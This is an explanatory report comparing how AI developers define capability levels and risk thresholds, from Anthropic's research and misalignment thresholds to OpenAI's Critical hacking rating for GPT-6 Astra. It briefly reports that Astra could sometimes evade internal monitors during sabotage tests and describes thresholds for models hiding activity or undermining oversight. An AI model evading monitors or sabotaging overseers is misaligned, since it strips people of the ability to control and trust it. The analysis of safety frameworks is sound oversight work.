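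The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capability far outstripped safety research.

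The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, still includes some conditional commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If several companies are close together and one of them has weak protections, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic can still choose to pause.

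Anthropic now uses ASLs only as names for protections it already has in place. Its policy now has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misalignment and one for automated research. None of them covers hacking, so Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra, although it tests its models for the same skills.

#### The two weapons thresholds

The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. Anthropic plans to keep protections for such a model at least as strong as ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for approved users, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters.

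CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches this level if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The team could manage the whole process with the model, but would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world if it had only the best models of 2023. At this level, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more kinds of request and to advise governments on how to detect the most worrying threats early.

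This wording dates from May 2026. The comparable 2025 threshold, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes and also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. A model could have met CBRN-4 by greatly speeding up the work of a team that already had experts, whereas to meet CB-2 it has to substitute for them.

Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is compatible with falling short of CB-2 under the current definition.

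#### Misalignment and automated research

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. The test is whether such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model might therefore be below the threshold when a company uses it as a chatbot and above it when the company uses it to train and test its successors.

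A model can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double relative to the fastest earlier pace that lasted at least three generations of models, provided that further acceleration also looks likely. METR's estimate is relevant to this doubling.

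Because progress in AI compounds, doubling its speed more than doubles its yearly gains. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. A company progressing at double speed would make two years of progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this definition would not cover a case where AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the two trends might continue to cancel out. The threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and the company admits that it has been hard to define.

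Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendation for the industry differ most at this threshold. The company plans to do ambitious security research and keep complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that even the most capable states could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse one to do so. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own.

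#### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic revised its thresholds in its May and July policy updates, and its August 14 risk report applied the new wording. The report also uses a second scale, which describes the risk that remains after safeguards. The estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose on that scale from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

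The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious. For about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters against biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors. Readers can learn from a published level which protections a company intends to use, but they need separate evidence that those protections are switched on everywhere.

### Google's critical, tracked and alert thresholds

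Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. Version 3.1, dated April 17, is built mainly around Critical Capability Levels. Google defines each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so if no protections were added.

Google defines five critical levels, three of them for misuse. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The hacking level uses the same standard of harm for high-impact cyberattacks. The level for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory, applies when a model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In each case Google compares the harm with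 the harm expected in a world without generative AI.

The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google's use of it has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google can use its own research speed as evidence for these levels because it doesn't expect outsiders to put more effort than it does into getting AI research out of its models, an assumption it doesn't make about misuse.

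Google does not fully assess every version of a model, so a model could reach a critical level between assessments. To prevent this, Google sets an alert threshold below the level. Suppose Google judged that a model reaches the hacking level when it can break into 16 of 20 practice networks, and that models typically learn to break into three more between assessments. An alert threshold of 13 would flag any model that might reach 16 before the next assessment. If models began to gain five networks in that time, Google would have to lower the threshold to 11 or test more often. Real alert thresholds need not be single scores, because Google can also use expert judgement and other evidence.

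When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it can raise the alert threshold instead of adding protections.

Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to single out the gravest threats, and version 3.1 later added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe ones. A model at a tracked level can already do significant harm, so these levels differ from alert thresholds, which give early warning. One tracked level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and applies when a model understands its circumstances and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule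 out that it would significantly undermine human control. The previous version had critical levels for misalignment, which Google now handles through this tracked level and the levels for AI research.

Before releasing a model at any of these levels, Google must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. At a critical level, it also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For AI research and stealth, the same requirements apply to high-risk use inside the company. None of the levels automatically stops development, but the security around the model must be adequate for development to continue.

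Google bases its security recommendations on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, in which each level corresponds to a more capable attacker. Google recommends a strengthened version of level 2 for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. It can accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

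### Where Microsoft, Meta and xAI differ

Microsoft still uses four levels (low, medium, high and critical), according to METR's December 2025 comparison. For weapons, the level depends on the skill of the person the model helps and the novelty of the threat. A model is rated medium if it gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat. It is rated high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one. It is rated critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to use a known threat.

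That last case would fit OpenAI's High level if the person had at least a basic technical background, because OpenAI reserves Critical in biology for new threats and for work the model does without people. The two companies could therefore label the same model differently even if they agreed about what it can do.

Microsoft's low level also covers a model that does not respond to questions about such weapons. Read literally, this definition gives a low rating to a knowledgeable model that refuses to answer. OpenAI does the opposite when it counts refusals as correct answers, which raises the model's capability score.

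Meta starts by listing catastrophic scenarios, then considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. The moderate and high levels depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario. Under this approach, a dangerous ability counts for less if people can already get it from another source.

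METR found that xAI and Magic, which builds AI for programming, rely more on numerical benchmarks than most other companies. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a description such as "meaningful help". But a company has to replace the number when models saturate the test, as happened to OpenAI with the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench.

### Other ways to build a scale

The UK AI Security Institute sorts hacking tasks into bands, from apprentice to expert, by how much experience a person would need to do them. An expert task typically requires more than ten years of experience. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute found that models completed about half of the apprentice tasks on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The bands classify tasks rather than models, so a model can have a high success rate in one band and a lower one in the next.

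Irregular also grades tasks, but by predicted difficulty, from Easy to Elite in FrontierCyber. Its grades show a model's hacking ability in more detail than OpenAI's two levels, and the institute's bands are easier for a non-specialist to interpret. But Irregular and the institute are testers, so neither scale obliges a developer to do anything.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, published in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones that determine how they can be developed and released. A green model is suitable for routine use with continued monitoring, while a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The developer of a red model must suspend development, release or both. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the laboratory considers intolerable.

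The zones depend on what the model can do, where people use it and who might cause harm, so they are closer to a rating of risk than OpenAI's levels are. When the laboratory tested models in July 2025, it placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and found that none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Those models are well over a year older than Astra.

### The scales compared

| Scale | What a level describes | Comparison point | Steps | What reaching a level requires |
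|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help for a person, work done alone or the effect on OpenAI's research | Tools of 2021 for High in biology, OpenAI's research in 2024, no fixed year for hacking | Two per field | High: security, plus safeguards before release in biology and hacking. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic | Help for a person, a model's role and access, or the pace of AI progress | Best models of 2023 for CB-2, pace before AI contributed much for research | Two for weapons, one each for misalignment and research | The company's own plans for protection, and delay only under certain competitive conditions |
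| Google | Help for a person, stealth, work done alone or the pace of AI progress | A world without generative AI for misuse, historical pace for research | Five critical and two tracked levels in all | Acceptable remaining risk and adequate security, plus a safety case at critical levels |
| Microsoft | Help for a person, in the case of weapons | Partly, information that is already public | Four | Protections and release decisions that depend on the level |
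| UK AI Security Institute | Tasks done alone | Human experience | Bands from apprentice to expert | Nothing |
| Irregular | Tasks done alone | Predicted difficulty | Four | Nothing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk in a particular setting | Early-warning and intolerable limits | Three | Green: monitoring. Yellow: stronger safeguards. Red: suspension |

The comparison point can determine when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 2 in 100 novices succeed at a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each new model adds three successes per 100. If the threshold is ten more successes than with the 2021 tools, the fourth model crosses it, with 12 more. If developers instead compare each model with the previous one, the gain is always three and no model crosses the threshold, even though the danger keeps growing.

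A fixed starting point prevents this, but then help that people could already get from older models counts against the newest one. Google measures ability against a world without generative AI, then accounts for what other public models can do when it decides how much protection is enough.

The thresholds for AI research differ even more. Suppose AI has tripled the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed much, and the pace looks likely to increase further. That would cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, and would probably count as substantial acceleration for Google, which gives no number. But it would fall short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical definition, assuming the pace in 2024 was similar to the pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic can also act on progress it expects, whereas Google's acceleration level requires the speed-up to have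 already happened.

European rules may require companies to extend their scales. A company that signs the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act has to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Astra is already at Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale for hacking. If OpenAI uses these levels as its tiers under the Code, it needs to add one above Critical.

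## How a set of scores becomes a level

Evaluations produce numbers, but developers define most of their levels in words, so someone has to decide which description a set of scores fits. A developer can choose a formula in advance that converts scores into a level, or it can ask experts to weigh all the evidence and decide. Anyone with the scores can apply the formula and get the same answer, which makes it hard for a company eager to release a model to skew the result. But a formula treats a score inflated by contamination as accurate. Experts can discount such a score, though they can also find reasons to discount a correct score that is inconvenient.

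### Irregular's fixed rule

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) sets out a rule for turning scores into a level. Testers sort their tasks by difficulty, run the model several times on each task and calculate its success rate at each difficulty. The rates form a curve that usually starts near 100% on the easiest tasks and ends near zero on the hardest. The testers choose a cut-off in advance, such as a 10% success rate. The model's level is the difficulty at which its curve falls to the cut-off.

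Here are invented results for two models.

| Difficulty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% |

Model A succeeds 12% of the time at difficulty 4 and 2% of the time at difficulty 5, so its curve crosses the 10% cut-off between them. If the curve is a straight line between those points, it drops ten percentage points over the step and reaches the cut-off after dropping two. The level is therefore 4 + 2/10, or 4.2. With a 50% cut-off, the crossing lies between difficulties 2 and 3. The curve drops 40 points over that step and reaches 50% after dropping 30, so the level is 2 + 30/40, or 2.75.

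The gap of almost one and a half levels comes entirely from the choice of cut-off. If a developer's threat model put the danger at level 4, model A would count as dangerous at the 10% cut-off but fall well short at the 50% cut-off. The cut-off can also change which model looks more dangerous. Model B ranks below model A at the 10% cut-off, with 3.9, but above it at the 50% cut-off, with 3.1.

A low cut-off is more cautious because it gives every model a higher level. It suits threats in which an attacker can keep trying, while a high cut-off suits attacks in which a single failure would alert the victim. But a low cut-off makes the level depend on rare successes, which are hard to measure. If the testers made 50 attempts at each difficulty, model A's 12% at difficulty 4 would represent six successes. Chance could easily have produced four instead, which would lower the model's level to about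 3.9 and keep it from reaching level 4.

Real results, including those from Irregular's own FrontierCyber tasks, are less orderly than these. If we number that test's four grades from 1 to 4, a 10% cut-off gives GPT-6 Astra a level of about 3.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 3.4, even though Astra solved two and a half times as many tasks. At a 50% cut-off, Astra's level is about 1.4 and Sol does not reach level 1. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that people making decisions often need one.

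Most attacks need several skills, so a level in one skill does not by itself describe a risk. Irregular therefore lists the combinations of skills that would be enough to carry out a threat, with a minimum level for each skill. A model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. For example, an attack might require either level 4 at moving through networks and level 3 at avoiding detection, or level 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. A model with levels of 4.2, 2.5 and 4.6 in those skills meets neither combination. If its level at avoiding detection rose to 3, it would meet the first, but its average across the three skills would barely change, so averaging can hide an important improvement.

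### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI sets thresholds for individual tests in advance but leaves the level to judgement. Its procedure covers every frontier model it plans to release and major changes to an existing model's release, such as letting customers train it further. It also covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them.

The procedure starts with automated tests, each with an indicative threshold. OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed dangers. Moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other, because a lower threshold flags more dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

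Each level has several tests, and the framework has no rule for how many a model must pass. Suppose a developer has four tests that err independently, each with a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model and a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one.

| Passes needed for the higher level | Harmless models rated too high | Dangerous models rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | 0.2% |
| At least two | 5% | 3% |
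| At least three | 0.4% | 18% |
| All four | 0.01% | 59% |

A developer that acts only when a model passes every test will miss more of the dangerous models than one that acts on a single pass. In practice the difference would be smaller than it is here, because tests of similar skills tend to be wrong about the same models.

OpenAI can check the automated results with what it calls deep dives, which include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities, evaluations by outside organisations, and laboratory studies. Staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as weaknesses in a test.

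The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model has not crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive before it decides. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above an indicative threshold does not automatically raise the level.

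If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. It can approve them, ask for more tests of how well they work, or recommend stronger ones.

The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The people who judge the evidence therefore answer to the person who decides on the release, which matters more when the procedure relies on judgement than when it follows a fixed rule.

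### Ruling a capability in or out

A few verified successes can show that a model has a capability if the threshold describes something narrow enough to demonstrate. One working attack is enough for a threshold such as "can break into this type of browser". A threshold such as "can break into many well-defended systems" also requires testers to argue that the model's successes would carry over to systems they did not try.

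To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to argue that the model's low scores do not come from poor elicitation or from testing the wrong skills. This becomes harder as models improve. The developer does not need to examine the hard parts of a task if the model fails at the easy parts. Once the model passes the easy tests, the developer has to find a harder test that it fails and show that the failure would prevent the harm.

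Often the evidence supports neither conclusion. The model may do very well on practice tasks though nobody has seen it do the dangerous task itself, or the remaining tests may be too new for anyone to know what a low score means. In either case, the developer cannot rule out the capability. OpenAI has no separate level for this situation, but under its framework it starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

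A simple calculation shows why developers tend to treat such a model as if it had the capability. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, through delays and refused requests, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 20. If there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards has an expected harm of 6 units. Safeguards that work are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

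The chance must be higher to justify a more expensive precaution. If the developer had to halt development, at a cost of 10, the chance would need to exceed 50%. The developer pays for most of the precautions, while other people would suffer most of the harm, so a developer that considered only its own losses would want much stronger evidence before halting development.

Astra's High rating in biology is precautionary in this way, because the model passed three of the four indicative thresholds but OpenAI has not confirmed in a laboratory how much it helps novices. A reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether a rating is precautionary or based on a demonstrated capability. Precautionary ratings also make levels less useful for tracking progress, because a model can move up a level when its developer loses confidence in a test, even if the model is no more capable.

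### Astra's Critical rating in hacking

In August 2026, OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out a capability to concluding that a model had it.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold and that many Astra workloads remained paused |
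| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI based the first announcement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. The assessment was preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

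OpenAI had more evidence by the time of its September 1 announcement, which cited Astra's results on known browser flaws, the two zero-days the model found during a newer version of that test, and the expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI gave no score at which a model becomes Critical, and instead judged whether this evidence fitted a written definition.

OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the part of that definition about zero-days in "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led attacks it described covered two products. Inferring "many" from two is reasonable, since Astra worked without technical direction from people and also found zero-days in other tests. A stricter panel could have waited for successes on more products and kept saying that it could not rule the capability out. That panel might well have required the same safeguards, because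 the expected harm would still have justified them.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving the paused work to more secure systems.

It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown resulted from the possibility that Astra was at Critical. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. It would probably have done this even if Astra had been clearly below Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on August 19 that the company had not said when its largest run would resume.

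On a literal reading, OpenAI followed the instruction. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI gave Astra that rating, it had already decided which safeguards the model needed. But if OpenAI's conclusion was right, it had probably been working on a Critical model for weeks before September 1. OpenAI also controls when it gives the rating, and if it always specifies the safeguards first, the instruction will never stop any work.

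There is good reason not to halt everything as soon as a developer suspects that a model is Critical. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out what it could do and to test the safeguards. A complete halt would have delayed this work as well as the work that made the model stronger. A clearer rule could stop training that increases a model's abilities while allowing evaluation and safety research to continue. OpenAI's restrictions in August partly did this, but they depended more on the security of each workload than on its purpose.

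OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision in August, but Astra got its rating first.

OpenAI also relied on judgement in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. It reported that, in a test using requests designed to trick models into giving prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards, including automatic monitors, have to deal with requests the model does not refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was more inclined than Sol to break security rules, and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

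OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### Anthropic's forecast about AI research

OpenAI rated a model that it could test. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research because of progress it expected. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one.

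Anthropic announced this in a securities filing, which it revised twice in about two weeks. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and said it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold based on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

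One day before the last revision, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where the company's research as a whole is heading.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for this threshold because benchmark results arrive late. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and needs three models to confirm that progress has sped up. If its research speed doubles today, confirmation will take about a year. By then the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in two years, and any safeguards that depended on the confirmation will be a year late.

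Observed progress had not settled the matter either. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In such a case, a forecast can justify action even if people still disagree about whether the threshold has already been crossed.

However, a forecast is harder to check than a test result. OpenAI could run more tests on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, but nobody can test models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment also covered forecasts for future models, so outsiders know the conclusion but not the calculation behind it.

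The immediate consequences are also unclear. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, although its policy includes plans for that event, such as systematic alignment assessments. In early December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when. If progress in 2027 falls short of a doubling, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or referred to a later date.

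## What the levels leave out

Even a correctly chosen level leaves out most of what a developer learned from its tests. That does little harm if the level only has to trigger the right protections, but it matters more when people use levels to track progress, compare companies or judge how likely a catastrophe is.

### Order without distance

Levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distances between them, like finishing places in a race. A model rated Critical has a more dangerous ability than one rated High in the same field, but the gap could be small or large.

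Suppose an analyst ranks models by overall danger, giving each field 0 points below High, 1 at High and 2 at Critical, and averaging the points. GPT-6 Astra is Critical in hacking, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, so it averages 1, the same as a hypothetical model that is High in all three fields. If Critical is worth 10 points instead, Astra averages 3.7 and ranks well above the other model, but if it is worth 1.5, Astra averages 0.8 and ranks below it. All three scales keep the levels in the same order, so the ranking depends on point values the analyst made up. OpenAI attaches safeguards to each field separately instead of averaging the levels, so it needs only their order.

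Coarse categories can also put risks in the wrong order. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed this in 2008 for risk matrices, which many organisations use to rate hazards. A matrix has categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell holds a rating such as low or medium. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards the wrong way round.

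If likelihood and severity are each measured from 0 to 1 and each scale is split at 0.5, a hazard in the lower half of both scales gets "low", and a hazard in the upper half of just one gets "medium".

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

The matrix gives the higher rating to the smaller risk. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "low" hazard has a larger expected harm than every "medium" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox found that matrices can perform worse than chance when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

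Developers' levels seldom include likelihood, though some combine two other scales, as Microsoft's weapons levels combine a person's skill and the novelty of the threat. OpenAI's High level in biology is about novices, who are numerous, while one part of its Critical level is about experts, who are few, so a model at the lower level could add more expected deaths. Suppose a High model gives each of 10,000 hostile novices an extra 0.01% chance of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths. If a Critical model gives each of 50 hostile experts an extra 0.2% chance of carrying out an attack that kills 5,000, it adds 500.

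The ranking would still be right if the Critical model could help the novices too, since it would then add both kinds of harm. A model that can guide an expert can probably help a novice, so the ranking should rarely be wrong within one field. Comparisons between fields are less reliable. Astra has a higher level in hacking than in biology, but its biology capabilities might still add more expected harm.

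### Unequal models at the same level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. In July, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its two sister models High. Someone who followed only the levels would have seen no change in hacking ability from February until Astra reached Critical in September.

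Critical is the highest level, so the scale cannot record further progress once a model reaches it. In the 11 weeks after it rated Astra, OpenAI gave the same rating to three more models: GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra adapted for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network in little more than a third of the time the original Astra took.

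OpenAI writes that it strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch after February, while the level stayed at High. In the GPT-6.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, it reports applying its strongest safeguards yet to models at the same level as Astra. OpenAI could argue that very different models can share a level if they need the same protections, but that doesn't fit well with this practice. The level evidently set a minimum, and staff decided how much more each model needed. That is probably better than freezing the safeguards between levels, but it means the published level no longer determines which safeguards a model gets.

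### The dispute over "hardened"

One of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level in hacking is by exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI concluded that Astra can do this. Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. "Hardened" means strengthened against attack, but not by how much, and people have applied the word to very different targets.

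| Target | Who calls it hardened | What the test leaves out | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of Chrome that runs code in web pages | OpenAI | The rest of the browser | Full score on known flaws |
| Public version of a browser | OpenAI | A live victim | Working attack |
| Operating system kernel | OpenAI | Getting an ordinary user account first | Full control |
| Targets that Irregular does not name | Irregular, as "fully hardened" | Internet access | No success |
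| The Zero Energy practice network | EconoTimes | Human defenders | Success in all 11 completed runs |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is more restrained and describes the network as having stronger security controls than an earlier, weakly defended network.

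OpenAI's and Irregular's findings are compatible, because the targets and conditions differed. But Irregular's result bears on the word "many" in the definition. If Irregular had tried ten fully hardened targets once each, ten failures would suggest, with 95% confidence, that Astra's success rate on such targets is below about 26%. Irregular doesn't give the number of targets, so outsiders can't calculate the actual limit. Even a success rate of 10% would let a model break into 100 of 1,000 hardened products. That would meet the definition if "many" means a large number, but fall well short if it means a large share.

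"Critical systems" is equally open to interpretation. It could cover a browser, which runs on a great many computers, but people also use the phrase for power grids and payment networks, and OpenAI did not report an attack on either. OpenAI's summary of its finding refers to "many well-protected systems", leaving out both "critical" and the requirement that the exploits cover flaws of all severity levels. That is an easier standard than the definition sets, though Astra may well meet the full definition or qualify as Critical by the other route.

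The wording matters at lower levels too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help that enables them to create known threats, and that this could mean enabling one novice in 10,000 or all of them.

Developers have decent reasons to use such words. A company may be tempted to train for the test if the threshold is a fixed number, and that number becomes useless once models saturate the test. Words also let experts count evidence that nobody anticipated, such as the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during a test about known ones. But a company can keep the flexible definition and still publish how it interpreted the words in a particular case. For Astra, OpenAI could have stated how many systems it counted as "many" and which protections a system must have to count as "hardened".

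### The same word at different companies

A hypothetical model gives people with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a known biological weapon, more than they could get from the tools of 2021. It has no other capabilities of concern. The companies' written definitions suggest the following ratings for this model.

| Company | Likely rating | Place on the company's weapons scale |
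|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Lower of two |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Lower of two |
| Microsoft | High | Third of four |
| Google | A Critical Capability Level, if the added harm is severe | Upper of two |

Google can use "critical" for roughly the ability that OpenAI calls High. A journalist who reported that Google had a critical model in biology and OpenAI had only a High one could be ranking the two models in the wrong order.

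A missing rating is just as easy to misread, because a developer may not rate a capability that its model has. Anthropic has no capability threshold for hacking, yet its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier company-network test, months before OpenAI rated Astra.

A common scale would solve this, but companies would first have to agree on which harms matter and what to compare a model with, and they might settle on the weakest definition they could all accept. Common tests need less agreement. The institute has run models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on its earlier network, and it expects to test other companies' models. A shared test can't show which protections a company must apply, but it is a much better basis for comparing two models than their levels are.

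### Abilities from more than one field

Developers rate a model's abilities in each field separately, but an attacker can combine them. Suppose an attack requires a model to write malicious code, which it manages 90% of the time, and to persuade a stranger to accept that code, which it manages 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds 9% of the time. If the model's success rate at persuasion rises to 50%, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. OpenAI's ratings would stay the same, because the model's hacking ability hasn't changed and OpenAI no longer has levels for persuasion.

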